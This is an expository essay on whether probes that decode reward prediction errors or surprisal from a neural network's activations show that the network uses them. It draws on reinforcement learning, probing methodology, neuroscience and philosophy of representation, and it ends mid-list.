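# Decoding an error signal versus showing that a network uses it

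## Prediction errors, activations and probes

A prediction error measures how far a prediction was from the actual outcome. To train an artificial neural network, a program computes the difference between the network's output and an outcome, then changes the network to bring its next output closer. Researchers can often also recover this kind of error from a trained network's internal activity using a linear probe, a simple statistical readout. A successful readout shows that the activity carries information about the error. Testing whether anything in the network uses that information requires different experiments.

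The question matters partly because some theories tie pleasure and displeasure to represented error, so that an outcome better than predicted feels good and a worse one feels bad. Applying such a theory to a neural network requires knowing whether the network itself represents the error or only an outside observer can calculate it.

### Value and the temporal-difference error

Most of this research concerns an error from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards without being given the correct answers. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a board position or a video-game screen. It takes an action, receives a reward r (a number, possibly negative) and moves to the next state s′. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with a reward k steps away weighted by γᵏ. The discount factor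 γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

True values satisfy a consistency condition. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the value expected in the state after it. An agent's learned estimates usually violate this condition, and the temporal-difference (TD) error measures the violation on one step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's estimate for the current state is 5, the step brings a reward of 1, and the estimate for the next state is 6. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The step went better than the estimate implied, so the learning rule raises the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

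V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

With α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. If the next state had been worth only 3, δ would have been −1.3 and the estimate would have dropped to 4.87. Sutton (1988) introduced TD methods as a general class and traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

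When the rule is applied many times, the effect of a reward spreads backward to the states that lead up to it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) illustrates this with a small grid world in which the reward is −1 for each ordinary move, −100 for walking off a cliff and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose α is 0.05, there is no discounting and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent reaches the goal, δ is 50, and the estimate for the square next to the goal rises to 2.5. On the next run, the move onto that square produces a positive δ even though its reward is −1, because the square's estimate is now 2.5. Neuroscientists had recorded a similar backward shift in the firing of dopamine neurons, which is why many of them came to regard dopamine as a biological TD error, though later findings have complicated that account. *Deep Reinforcement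 Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes δ as "positive surprise or disappointment". This is a helpful guide to the sign of δ, but nothing in the formula requires a feeling.

The TD error also differs from the error in the value estimate, because it compares one estimate with another and both may be wrong. An untrained agent whose estimates are all zero gets δ = 0 on any step without reward, however large the true value. In an environment with some randomness, even perfectly accurate estimates produce non-zero TD errors on individual steps, though these average to zero. A probe could therefore track one of these quantities without tracking the other.

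### Surprisal

A language model makes a different kind of prediction, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text. The surprisal of the token that then appears is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits.

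Surprisal is never negative and does not involve reward, so it cannot distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If an agent expects a 1% chance of finding a large prize behind a door and a 1% chance of finding a large fine, either discovery has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, but the TD error is strongly positive for the prize and strongly negative for the fine. Surprisal can also be high when the TD error is zero, as when a very unlikely event leaves the agent exactly as well off as it expected.

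Surprisal is only one way to define surprise precisely. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collect 18 mathematical definitions and sort them according to whether they measure a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, a mismatch corrected for confidence, or the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. For example, each toss of a coin known to be fair has a surprisal of 1 bit, but it changes no belief about the coin, so its surprise in the belief-change sense is zero. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that some definitions become indistinguishable under certain conditions. They had brain recordings in mind, but a researcher who reports a "surprise" signal in a neural network faces the same problem and has to choose inputs that distinguish the candidate definitions.

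### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of earlier units, multiplies each by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The connection strengths are the network's weights. Training sets the weights, usually by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final error. The activations are the numbers that the units produce for one input. A network computes new activations for each input but keeps the same weights unless someone trains it further. In recurrent networks, the connections include loops, so activations can also hold information about earlier inputs.

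A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, and writes to it by adding its own output. Attention layers also move information from one token's stream to another's. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so at a given point the stream can still contain information that no later layer reads.

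### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a way of taking measurements inside a network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations at once. To build one for the TD error, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and works out the correct δ for each input. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b such that

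w · h + b ≈ δ

for as many of the recorded cases as possible. For a label that is a category instead of a number, the probe outputs a probability for each category, but the principle is the same. Only w and b change during fitting. Alain and Bengio block any influence of the probe on the network itself, so that the measurement leaves the thing measured as it was.

A probe has to be scored on data that wasn't used to fit it, because a probe with enough inputs can fit almost anything. Some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million activations each, far more than the number of examples in most probing datasets. For a numerical label such as δ, the usual score is R², the share of the label's variation that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

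A good score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, which is a stronger condition than the information being present. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict the class of a picture. A probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of held-out pictures, while one on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The layers had rearranged the information so that a linear probe could read it. They had not added any information about the picture, because each layer works only with the output of previous layers.

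A probe's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, as Belinkov (2021) illustrates in *Probing Classifiers* with a hypothetical score of 87.8. Researchers have used the score from always guessing the most common label, or the score of a probe on the same network with random weights. For probes on words, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training a second probe on randomly assigned word labels and subtracting its score from the real probe's. The difference, which they call selectivity, is small when the real probe has simply memorized its examples. But researchers train the probe after the network, and even a highly selective probe does not establish that the network's own predictions depend on the property it detects. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method.

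### Three places where an error can be

The symbol δ can refer to three things. In the training program, it is a number that ordinary software computes to change the weights. In the network's activations, it would be a unit, or a direction across many units, whose level follows the error while the network runs. It can also exist only in a researcher's analysis, where the researcher calculates it afterwards from recorded rewards and value estimates and uses it as a label for a probe.

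The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games, shows how separate these can be. Its input is a stack of the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output is one number for each available action, Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The rest happens outside the network:

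1. The program picks the action with the highest Q, or now and then a random one, and sends it to the game.
2. The game returns a reward and a new image. The program stores the old images, the action, the reward and the new images in a memory of up to a million frames.
3. The program draws 32 stored transitions at random. For each it runs the network on the old and the new images and computes δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions available in the new state.
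4. It uses these errors to adjust the weights.

The network receives only images as input, never δ or the reward. The training program uses the error, which affects the network only by slightly changing its weights. The program usually trains on earlier moments of play rather than the current one. Once the memory is full, the chance that the latest transition is among the 32 drawn is roughly 32 in a million. When training stops and the agent plays with fixed weights, nobody needs to compute δ, although a researcher can still fit a probe for it.

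In actor-critic agents, too, the program computes the error outside the network. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with two sets of outputs, the probabilities of the actions (the actor) and an estimate of V(s) (the critic), which share all the earlier layers. The program lets the agent play for a few steps, adds the discounted rewards to the discounted estimated value of the state it has reached, and subtracts the estimated value of the state it started from. Over a single step, the result is exactly δ. If the result is positive, the program changes the weights to make the chosen action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. This account does not apply to some agents, such as the recurrent ones that Jensen describes, which receive the previous reward as an input and learn within an episode while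 their weights stay fixed.

An ordinary DQN does not receive δ as an input. If a probe recovers δ from its activations, either the network computes something like δ from the images, or the probe computes δ from other information in the activations.

### Which TD error a label means

Researchers have long described the TD error in two ways, as the difference between a target and a prediction and as the difference between successive predictions. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that these descriptions are not equivalent in deep networks. They call the target minus the prediction, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the explicit error. They compute the implicit error by subtracting the network's prediction for a state and action before a weight update from its prediction for the same state and action after the update, then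 dividing by the step size α. The successive predictions therefore come from successive versions of the weights, whereas Samuel's checkers program compared two successive positions, V(s′) − V(s).

If the agent keeps its estimates in a table with one entry per state and action, the two errors are equal, because the update moves the entry by αδ. They differ even when the prediction is a weighted sum of features, w · x. The update then adds αδx to the weights, which moves the prediction by αδ times the squared length of x. If that squared length is 4, an explicit error of 1.4 corresponds to an implicit error of 5.6. Updating on a batch of transitions widens the gap, because the error on each transition also shifts the predictions for the others. If the network is non-linear, no simple formula links the two errors.

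Rojas and Lee measured the gap on a pole-balancing task and on the Atari game Breakout, with four runs of each agent. The gap was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear predictor, and larger for a network of 6.7 million weights than for one of 0.4 million. It shrank as learning stabilized. They attribute the increase to non-linearity, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. The two-layer network also learned from batches, which the linear predictor did not, and the Breakout networks have the same number of layers and differ in width. The algebraic result for the linear case is more certain. The choice between the explicit and implicit error can still matter in practice. In a type of agent that uses the TD error to keep a running estimate of its average reward, the explicit error could make that estimate diverge, while the implicit error stabilized it.

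"TD error" is therefore an incomplete description of a probe's target. The explicit error needs only a reward and the predictions of one fixed network. The implicit error needs a weight update, and researchers usually probe networks with frozen weights, so it is undefined unless someone simulates an update. The explicit error also depends on which reward is used. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 while training the DQN, so a researcher who computes δ from the raw game score is probing for a number that the training program never used.

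## Why a probe can find an error that nothing in the network computes

### The error inherits decodability from its parts

A linear probe can recover the TD error from any layer that carries its three ingredients. Suppose that weighted sums of the activations h give the reward r, the value V of the state the agent has just left, and the value V′ of the state it has reached:

r = w_r · h + b_r

V = w_V · h + b_V

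V′ = w_V′ · h + b_V′

Substituting these into δ = r + γV′ − V gives

δ = (w_r + γw_V′ − w_V) · h + (b_r + γb_V′ − b_V)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, the same form as a linear probe. A researcher who fits a probe directly to δ will therefore find these weights, or others that work as well, even if no unit or later weight in the network subtracts one value from the other.

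Take a network with a layer of just three numbers, r = 1, V′ = 0.5 and V = 0.8, and let γ be 0.9. A probe with weights 1, 0.9 and −1 gives 1 + 0.45 − 0.8 = 0.65, which is exactly δ. The policy, the part of the network that chooses the action, reads only V′. Say that it keeps going in the same direction whenever V′ is above 0.4. If the reward had been 0 instead of 1, the probe would have given −0.35, a disappointment instead of a pleasant surprise, and the policy would have done the same thing. The subtraction happens only in the researcher's analysis. (Deleting the probe's direction from the layer would still disturb this policy, because the direction includes V′.)

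A probe can also decode any other weighted sum of the three numbers from the same layer. For example, a probe with weights of 1, 0.9 and 1 recovers r + γV′ + V, which has no role in TD learning, with an R² of 1. A probe for the TD error of an agent with a different discount factor also gets an R² of 1.

Real agents often have the information needed to calculate the error, which depends on the reward, the value of the new state (V′) and the value of the previous state (V). If an agent's value output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, V′ is linearly decodable from that layer by construction once the agent has reached the new state. The reward often depends on something visible, such as arriving at a goal. Decoding V requires some information about the previous state, which a recurrent network can keep in its activations and a DQN can get from its stack of four images.

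Real probes are imperfect, and their errors add up when the probes are combined to estimate δ. Successive states usually have similar values, so δ is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose V and V′ each have a variance of 100, δ has a variance of 4, and each value probe has an R² of 0.99, which leaves an error variance of 1. If the reward probe is exact, γ is close to 1 and the value probes err independently, the combined probe has an error variance of about 2 and an R² of about 0.5. An R² of 0.5 for δ alongside 0.99 for value is then about what we would see if δ could be decoded only because its parts can. In a layer that stored only the difference, δ would be easy to decode and its parts would be hard.

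The derivation covers only weighted sums. The absolute error, |δ|, is not a weighted sum of r, V′ and V, so the derivation does not explain why a linear probe can recover it. The network may have computed |δ|, or the layer may carry something correlated with it.

### Correlates, borrowed labels and powerful probes

Reward is the most obvious variable that correlates with δ. Suppose an agent takes gambles that pay +1 or −1, and the chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, each equally often. The gamble ends with the payment, so V′ is 0 and δ is the payment minus its expected value. A probe that decodes only whether the agent won or lost will have an R² of 0.83 for δ, without any information about what the agent expected. If every gamble had a 50% chance of winning, the expected value would always be 0 and the R² would be 1.

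Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, encountered this problem in recordings from the human nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine signals. Epilepsy patients with electrodes there accepted or refused gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss. The stakes varied, so the expected value did too. After the outcome appeared, the recordings correlated with the prediction error in all five patients whose recordings were usable. But when they tested for reward and expectation separately, the difference between gains and losses explained the signals better than the prediction error did. Only one patient showed any effect of expected value after the outcome, and its pattern did not fit a prediction error. The sample is too small to settle what the region does in general, but the results show how a correlation with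 δ can mislead.

Other correlates depend on the task. Rare words are more surprising on average, so a probe for surprisal may be decoding word frequency. In a maze with one reward at the exit, value depends on the distance to the exit, so a value probe may be decoding the layout. A brain area can also respond to one kind of surprise and not another. In *Multiple systems in macaques for tracking prediction errors*, monkeys usually received one or three drops of juice and occasionally two, so two drops were rare but matched the average. A stimulus also sometimes appeared in an unexpected place. Part of the lateral prefrontal cortex responded to the unexpected place and showed no effect of the reward prediction error.

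The labels can also cause trouble, because researchers who study brains have to estimate what the subject expected, usually with a learning model fitted to the subject's choices. In *Beyond negative valence*, a study of an antidepressant, the errors from a fitted reinforcement-learning model and those from a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities optimally, correlated above 0.99. A decoder that recovers one set of labels will recover the other almost equally well, so decoding cannot show which of the two the brain computes, if it computes either. With an artificial network, a researcher can partly avoid this problem by calculating δ from the network's own value output. Labels from a separate model or from the true values of the states still have the problem.

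A probe may also compute the error itself, so the more it can compute, the less we can infer about the network from its success. A probe with its own hidden layer can do calculations that a weighted sum cannot. It needs only two hidden units to compute |δ| from the three-number layer, one for the positive part of δ and one for the negative part. A large enough probe could work out the values from the screen images alone.

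### Controls on the probe

The random-label control helps to identify probes powerful enough to learn a task themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied it to part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, with similar accuracy on the real task. A probe that is not selective may have learned only that "walk" goes with "verb", an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

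Later work has questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* argues that the control poorly matches the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize the list and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn the control task. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* tested this by replacing the trained language model with a random one. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially, so the control score depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe.

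Even a perfect control of this kind would not detect an inherited error. If each of 10,000 transitions in the three-number network is labelled with a random number, a probe with three weights and a constant will have an R² close to 0 for the random numbers and exactly 1 for δ. The probe passes the control even though the network doesn't compute δ.

Fitting the same probe to the raw input is more informative. In a grid world with 25 squares, for example, the input might be a list of 25 numbers marking the old square with a 1, a second such list for the new square, and the reward. For any fixed set of value estimates, V and V′ are then weighted sums of the input, with the estimates as the weights, so a probe on the raw input recovers δ perfectly before the network has computed anything. When the input is an image, the probe will usually do much worse on the raw input. If it then does better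 on a later layer, the network has made the information easier to extract, but it may have done so by estimating values without comparing them.

Partial correlations can rule out a particular rival explanation, such as word frequency or reward. They measure whether two quantities still vary together after a regression has removed what each shares with a third. They cannot control for r, V′ and V all at once, because these determine δ completely and none of its variation would remain. A better test is to regress a single unit's activity on all three. The coefficients on r, V′ and V should be in the ratio 1 : γ : −1 for a unit that carries δ, and 1 : 0 : 0 for a unit that carries only reward. No unit in the three-number network passes this test. The output of a fitted probe always passes, because the researcher chose its weights to match δ, so the test is only worth running on a unit or direction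 that the researcher picked without using δ.

### Axiomatic tests

Neuroscientists have a version of this test that doesn't require knowing how much the subject values anything. It comes from the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, who wanted to check whether dopamine really signals a reward prediction error. Caplin and Dean (2007), in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, consider a subject who receives a prize from a lottery with known odds, which also avoids any assumption about how the subject learns. They state three conditions that the signal must meet:

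- Coherent prize dominance: if one prize produces a larger signal than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that can yield both.
- Coherent lottery dominance: if a prize produces a larger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must hold for every other prize that both lotteries can yield.
- No surprise equivalence: a prize that was certain in advance must produce the same signal whatever the prize is.

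With only two prizes, a signal meets these conditions if and only if it can be written as a prediction error. This means one can assign a reward to each prize and each lottery so that the signal rises with the reward received, falls with the reward expected, and takes the same value whenever the two are equal. With more prizes, the proof also requires two technical continuity conditions. *Dopamine, Reward Prediction Error, and Economics* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) developed these foundations for economists.

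Applied to gambles that can only be won or lost, the conditions separate δ from its usual rivals:

| Signal | Prize dominance | Lottery dominance | No surprise equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus expectation | holds | holds | holds |
| Reward alone | holds | holds | fails |
| Expectation alone | holds | holds | fails |
| Reward plus expectation | holds | holds | fails |
| Surprisal | fails | fails | holds |

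Surprisal fails on dominance because a win is more surprising than a loss when the odds are poor and less surprising when they are good. The table also shows that an experiment has to include outcomes that are certain, because otherwise reward alone would pass.

Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, reports a test in which 14 volunteers won or lost $5 in lotteries with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. Two were excluded because they moved too much in the scanner. The researchers located the nucleus accumbens mainly by its anatomy, so they did not select the signal for its resemblance to an error. Its activity met all three conditions for a reward prediction error, but Caplin adds that this result may combine two separate signals with different timing. The same thing could happen in an artificial network if a researcher averaged a unit that stores reward with one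 that stores the negative of expected value. The average would meet the conditions even though neither unit does so alone.

Failing the conditions is more decisive, because it rules out every possible assignment of rewards. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, found that activity in the anterior insula, a fold of the cortex, violates the conditions, and suggested that it reflects how salient an outcome is. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* reports similar evidence. The region responded more to an outcome that had been uncertain than to the same outcome when it had been certain, whether the liquid was pleasant or unpleasant and whether or not it came.

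Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012), in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, used magnetic recordings, which are much faster than a brain scanner. Seventeen people gambled for £1 a time. About 200 milliseconds after the outcome, the recordings showed separate signals for whether it was a win and how probable it had been. A signal that met the conditions appeared only at about 320 milliseconds. A probe able to multiply the two early signals could therefore have decoded the error about 120 milliseconds before the recordings showed one. The search covered many sensors and time points with a lenient statistical threshold, so the exact timing is uncertain. Electrical recordings from the same sessions did not meet the conditions, although many researchers had treated the difference between electrical responses to wins and losses as a prediction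 error.

Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026), in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, applied the conditions to sweating, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing in people who were expecting electric shocks. They pooled eight earlier studies with 264 participants and added a new one with 29, in which the chance of a shock was 20, 50 or 80%. All four responses differed between shock and no shock, but none changed with the probability of a shock as a signed or unsigned error would. Correlating the responses with surprising events could easily have suggested that they reflected an error.

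A signal that meets the conditions may still be far from proportional to the error. The cube of δ meets them, for example, because they depend only on which signals are larger than others. The conditions also don't cover what happens to the signal afterwards.

### The decoder's dictum

The step from decoding to representation has its own literature in the philosophy of neuroscience. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum: if a researcher can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By "represents" they mean that the activity carries the information and plays a role in the system because it does. They reconstruct the case for the dictum as follows:

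1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the experimental conditions.
2. If a group of neurons encodes something for the brain to use, there must be some way to decode it.
3. To represent something is to carry information about it, in the sense of being reliably caused by it, in a format that the system can use.
4. A linear classifier works much like the brain's own readout, since a neuron can combine its inputs in something like a weighted sum. What the classifier can extract is therefore in a format that the brain can use.
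5. So decoding is good evidence of representation.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that decoding reveals information and that a code must be decodable, and they grant the account of representation for the sake of argument. They reject the fourth premise because a linear classifier may be a plausible model of a neuron and still be what they call "informationally greedy", meaning that it exploits any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain ignores.

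Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists already know much about what the neurons encode. Classifiers can tell from brain scans which way a striped pattern is tilted, although each point in the scan covers too large an area to resolve the columns of cells that respond to different tilts. The classifier may be exploiting an uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or a response to the edges of the pattern, and it would succeed with any of them. Motion is an even clearer example, because one study decoded its direction with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the area that specializes in motion.

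They do not think that predicting behavior is enough to defend the dictum, because information the brain doesn't use can correlate with information it does use. They would put more trust in a result that uses a psychological model to connect the geometry of the activity to behavior. In some experiments, for example, people responded faster when the activity lay further from the classifier's decision boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

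A defender of decoding can reply that the fourth premise is much safer for artificial networks. The researcher records every activation exactly, so the data aren't blurred as they are in a brain scan. The layers of a transformer also take weighted sums of the residual stream, so if a linear probe recovers δ from the stream, the next layer could recover it in one step with suitable weights. The probe's success therefore shows something about the format of the information, and makes it somewhat more likely that the network uses δ.

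How much a successful probe raises the probability that a network uses δ depends on how often δ would be decodable anyway. Suppose a probe would succeed in 95% of networks that use δ and in 80% of those that don't, because most of them carry the three ingredients. Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability of use from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. These figures are invented, but whenever decoding succeeds in almost all networks, a failure changes the probability more than a success does.

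Ritchie and colleagues also warn against relying on failures to decode. In one part of the macaque brain, single neurons clearly distinguish individual faces, but a classifier working from brain scans could not. Coarse measurement is less likely to explain a failure when a researcher can record every unit, but the network might still encode δ non-linearly, hold it at a different layer, or use a different discount factor from the one in the labels. If the probes are accurate enough, a failure does show that at least one of r, V and V′ is not linearly decodable from that layer, because δ would be linearly decodable if all three were.

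The reply therefore shows that δ is available to later layers. Whether any of them uses it depends on their weights, which the probe does not examine. In the three-number network, inspecting the weights is enough to rule this out, because the policy gives no weight to r or V and so cannot be responding to δ. In a large network, thousands of units read from the same activations, with non-linear steps in between, so a researcher usually has to change the activations and observe the effect.

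## What it means for a network to use an error signal

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The agent is a recurrent network whose weights no longer change, but its activations can carry an estimate of each lever's reward from one pull to the next. It estimates 5 for the left lever, pulls it, and receives 7. Each pull ends the round, so there is no next state to value and the error is δ = 7 − 5 = 2. A researcher finds a unit whose activation, z, equals δ after every pull, so here z = 2.

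The network uses z as an error if z moves the next estimate toward the payout. In the ideal case,

V_new = V + αz

With α at 0.25, a payout of 7 raises the estimate from 5 to 5.5. The researcher can test this by setting z by hand after the same payout. The estimate should fall to 4.5 if z is −2, stay at 5 if z is 0, and rise to 6 if z is 4. Real networks may not follow the equation exactly, since a good learner lowers α as its estimates become more reliable, and in some agents only the choices are easy to observe. At a minimum, a higher z must raise the later estimate or make the agent choose the lever more often, and a larger error must have a larger effect. Surprisal has no sign, so the update should be toward what occurred. In a language model, a higher signal should lead to a larger increase in the probability of the same continuation the next time a similar context appears.

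A signal's consumer is whatever reads the signal and does something because of it. In this agent, the consumer is the part of the network that updates the estimate. A signal could have several consumers, or none.

### What a consumer adds to a correlation

Some philosophers think that a signal's consumer, meaning whatever receives and responds to it, partly determines what the signal represents. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive.

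Ruth Millikan developed an influential version of this idea, in which every representation passes from a producer to one or more consumers, and natural selection or learning has fitted them to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates it with a frog. The frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that darts out the tongue consumes that signal. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which it normally does only if the signal coincides with food. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore represents food rather than small, dark, moving things. Millikan holds that the producer also helps determine the content, and rejects many readers' conclusion that the consumer alone does so.

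The same reasoning applies to z. If the agent's estimate is 5 on every pull, z correlates perfectly with both the payout and the error, so correlation gives no reason to describe z as one rather than the other. But a consumer that adds αz to the estimate improves it reliably only if z matches the gap between payout and estimate. Neuroscientists also choose among correlates in this way. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* points out that place cells respond to an animal's location, but their activity also correlates with the direction the animal is about to take, and nobody claims that the cells represent whatever they correlate with most.

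A consumer also makes it possible for a signal to be wrong. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If a small fox causes Joan's belief that a cat is present, the theory implies that her belief was about cats or small foxes, so she made no mistake. In the lever game, noise might push z to −2 after a payout of 7. The consumer would then lower the estimate when it should have raised it, so z would be wrong in a clear sense.

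In Nicholas Shea's theory, a component represents a property if it carries correlational information that helps to explain how the system performs a task, and if selection or learning has made that performance robust. In a reply to critics, Shea adds that misrepresentation explains failures. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes how Shea applies this approach to actor-critic systems in the brain, and interprets their error signal as indicating how inaccurate an estimate of expected reward was. Figdor disagrees in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, arguing that error signals are evaluations with their own purpose and standards, which a system can use to adjust itself, and are not plausibly representations. Both sides give the signal a role in adjustment, so an experiment can test for that role without settling whether the signal is a representation.

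### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. Harding splits a network at a chosen layer, so that the earlier part produces an activation and the later part turns it into an output. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Harding then proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent a property of the input:

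- Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property on held-out inputs with a sufficiently low loss.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task. The test is an "ablate" intervention, which changes the activation so that probes become less certain about the property. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information.
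- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong about a particular input. The test is a "correct" intervention, which moves the probes' predictions toward the truth. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the input.

Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, pushing the activation toward "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. A researcher could test z the same way, by finding pulls on which z is wrong, such as one where z is 0 instead of 2 after a payout of 7, and replacing z with the correct value. If the network uses z as an error, its next estimate should become more accurate.

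The ablate intervention has to meet two further conditions. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract a property, so the intervention must reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly extract it the way they do. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, because otherwise the output might get worse for an unrelated reason. Experiments can only approximate these conditions. Amnesic probing, for instance, deletes only what linear probes can find. Harding suggests training several probes for each property, controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing any side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

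For the TD error, the two conditions conflict in any layer from which linear probes can decode r, V′ and V, because those three probes can be combined into one that decodes δ. An intervention that leaves the three outputs unchanged also leaves the combined probe's output unchanged, even if it silences a unit that the network uses. So no intervention can hide δ from every probe while preserving the reward and both values. An experimenter can instead change only the candidate unit and ignore the combined probe. If the next estimate changes, some later computation depends on the unit. If it doesn't, the network may still be computing the error from r, V′ and V somewhere else.

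### Four kinds of evidence in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues sort the evidence for representation into four kinds. An earlier version, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), called these kinds desiderata. In their example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while a researcher looks for brain activity that represents ripeness. Let F be the feature of interest (ripeness), N the other features (such as color) and A the activity. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and mutual information, I, measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given".

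- Sensitivity, I(F; A) / H(F), is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the activity removes. Researchers usually estimate it with a decoder.
- Specificity, I(F; A) / H(A), is the share of the variation in the activity that reflects ripeness.
- Invariance, 1 − I(N; A | F) / H(A | F), is high if the activity doesn't depend on color among apples of the same ripeness.
- Functionality means that the brain uses the information downstream, for instance in deciding whether to eat the apple.

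High scores on the first two measures can still mislead. In the earlier gambles, which pay +1 or −1 with a 25, 50 or 75% chance of winning, each equally often, the error has six possible values and an entropy of about 2.46 bits. A unit that stores only whether the agent won has an entropy of 1 bit, and the error fully determines its value. The unit's sensitivity to the error is therefore 1 / 2.46, or about 0.41, and its specificity is 1, although it doesn't compare the outcome with what the agent expected. Pohl and colleagues also define a conditional sensitivity, which holds a rival feature fixed. The unit's value is the same for every win and the same for every loss, so its sensitivity to the error given the outcome is 0, whereas that of a unit that stored δ would be 1.

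Functionality is different because it concerns use, and as Pohl and colleagues put it, "Use implies causality". In their example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple, activity spills over into one brain area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and another area monitors the person's own behavior. Both areas could correlate with ripeness and with the decision to eat, but neither informs the decision. Recordings alone can't exclude this possibility, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the activity directly. In one experiment they cite, researchers stimulated neurons in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains, and the monkeys' reports of how a pattern was moving shifted toward the direction those neurons preferred. The stimulation did more than disrupt the monkeys' judgments, because what the neurons encoded predicted which way the reports would shift.

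### Four grades of use

An effect on the output can have little to do with the error. Claims that a network uses a decodable error can mean four different things:

1. No effect. In one version of the lever agent, every connection leading out of the unit has a weight of zero. The researcher can set z to −2 or 20, and the next estimate and choice stay the same. A probe still decodes δ from z perfectly.
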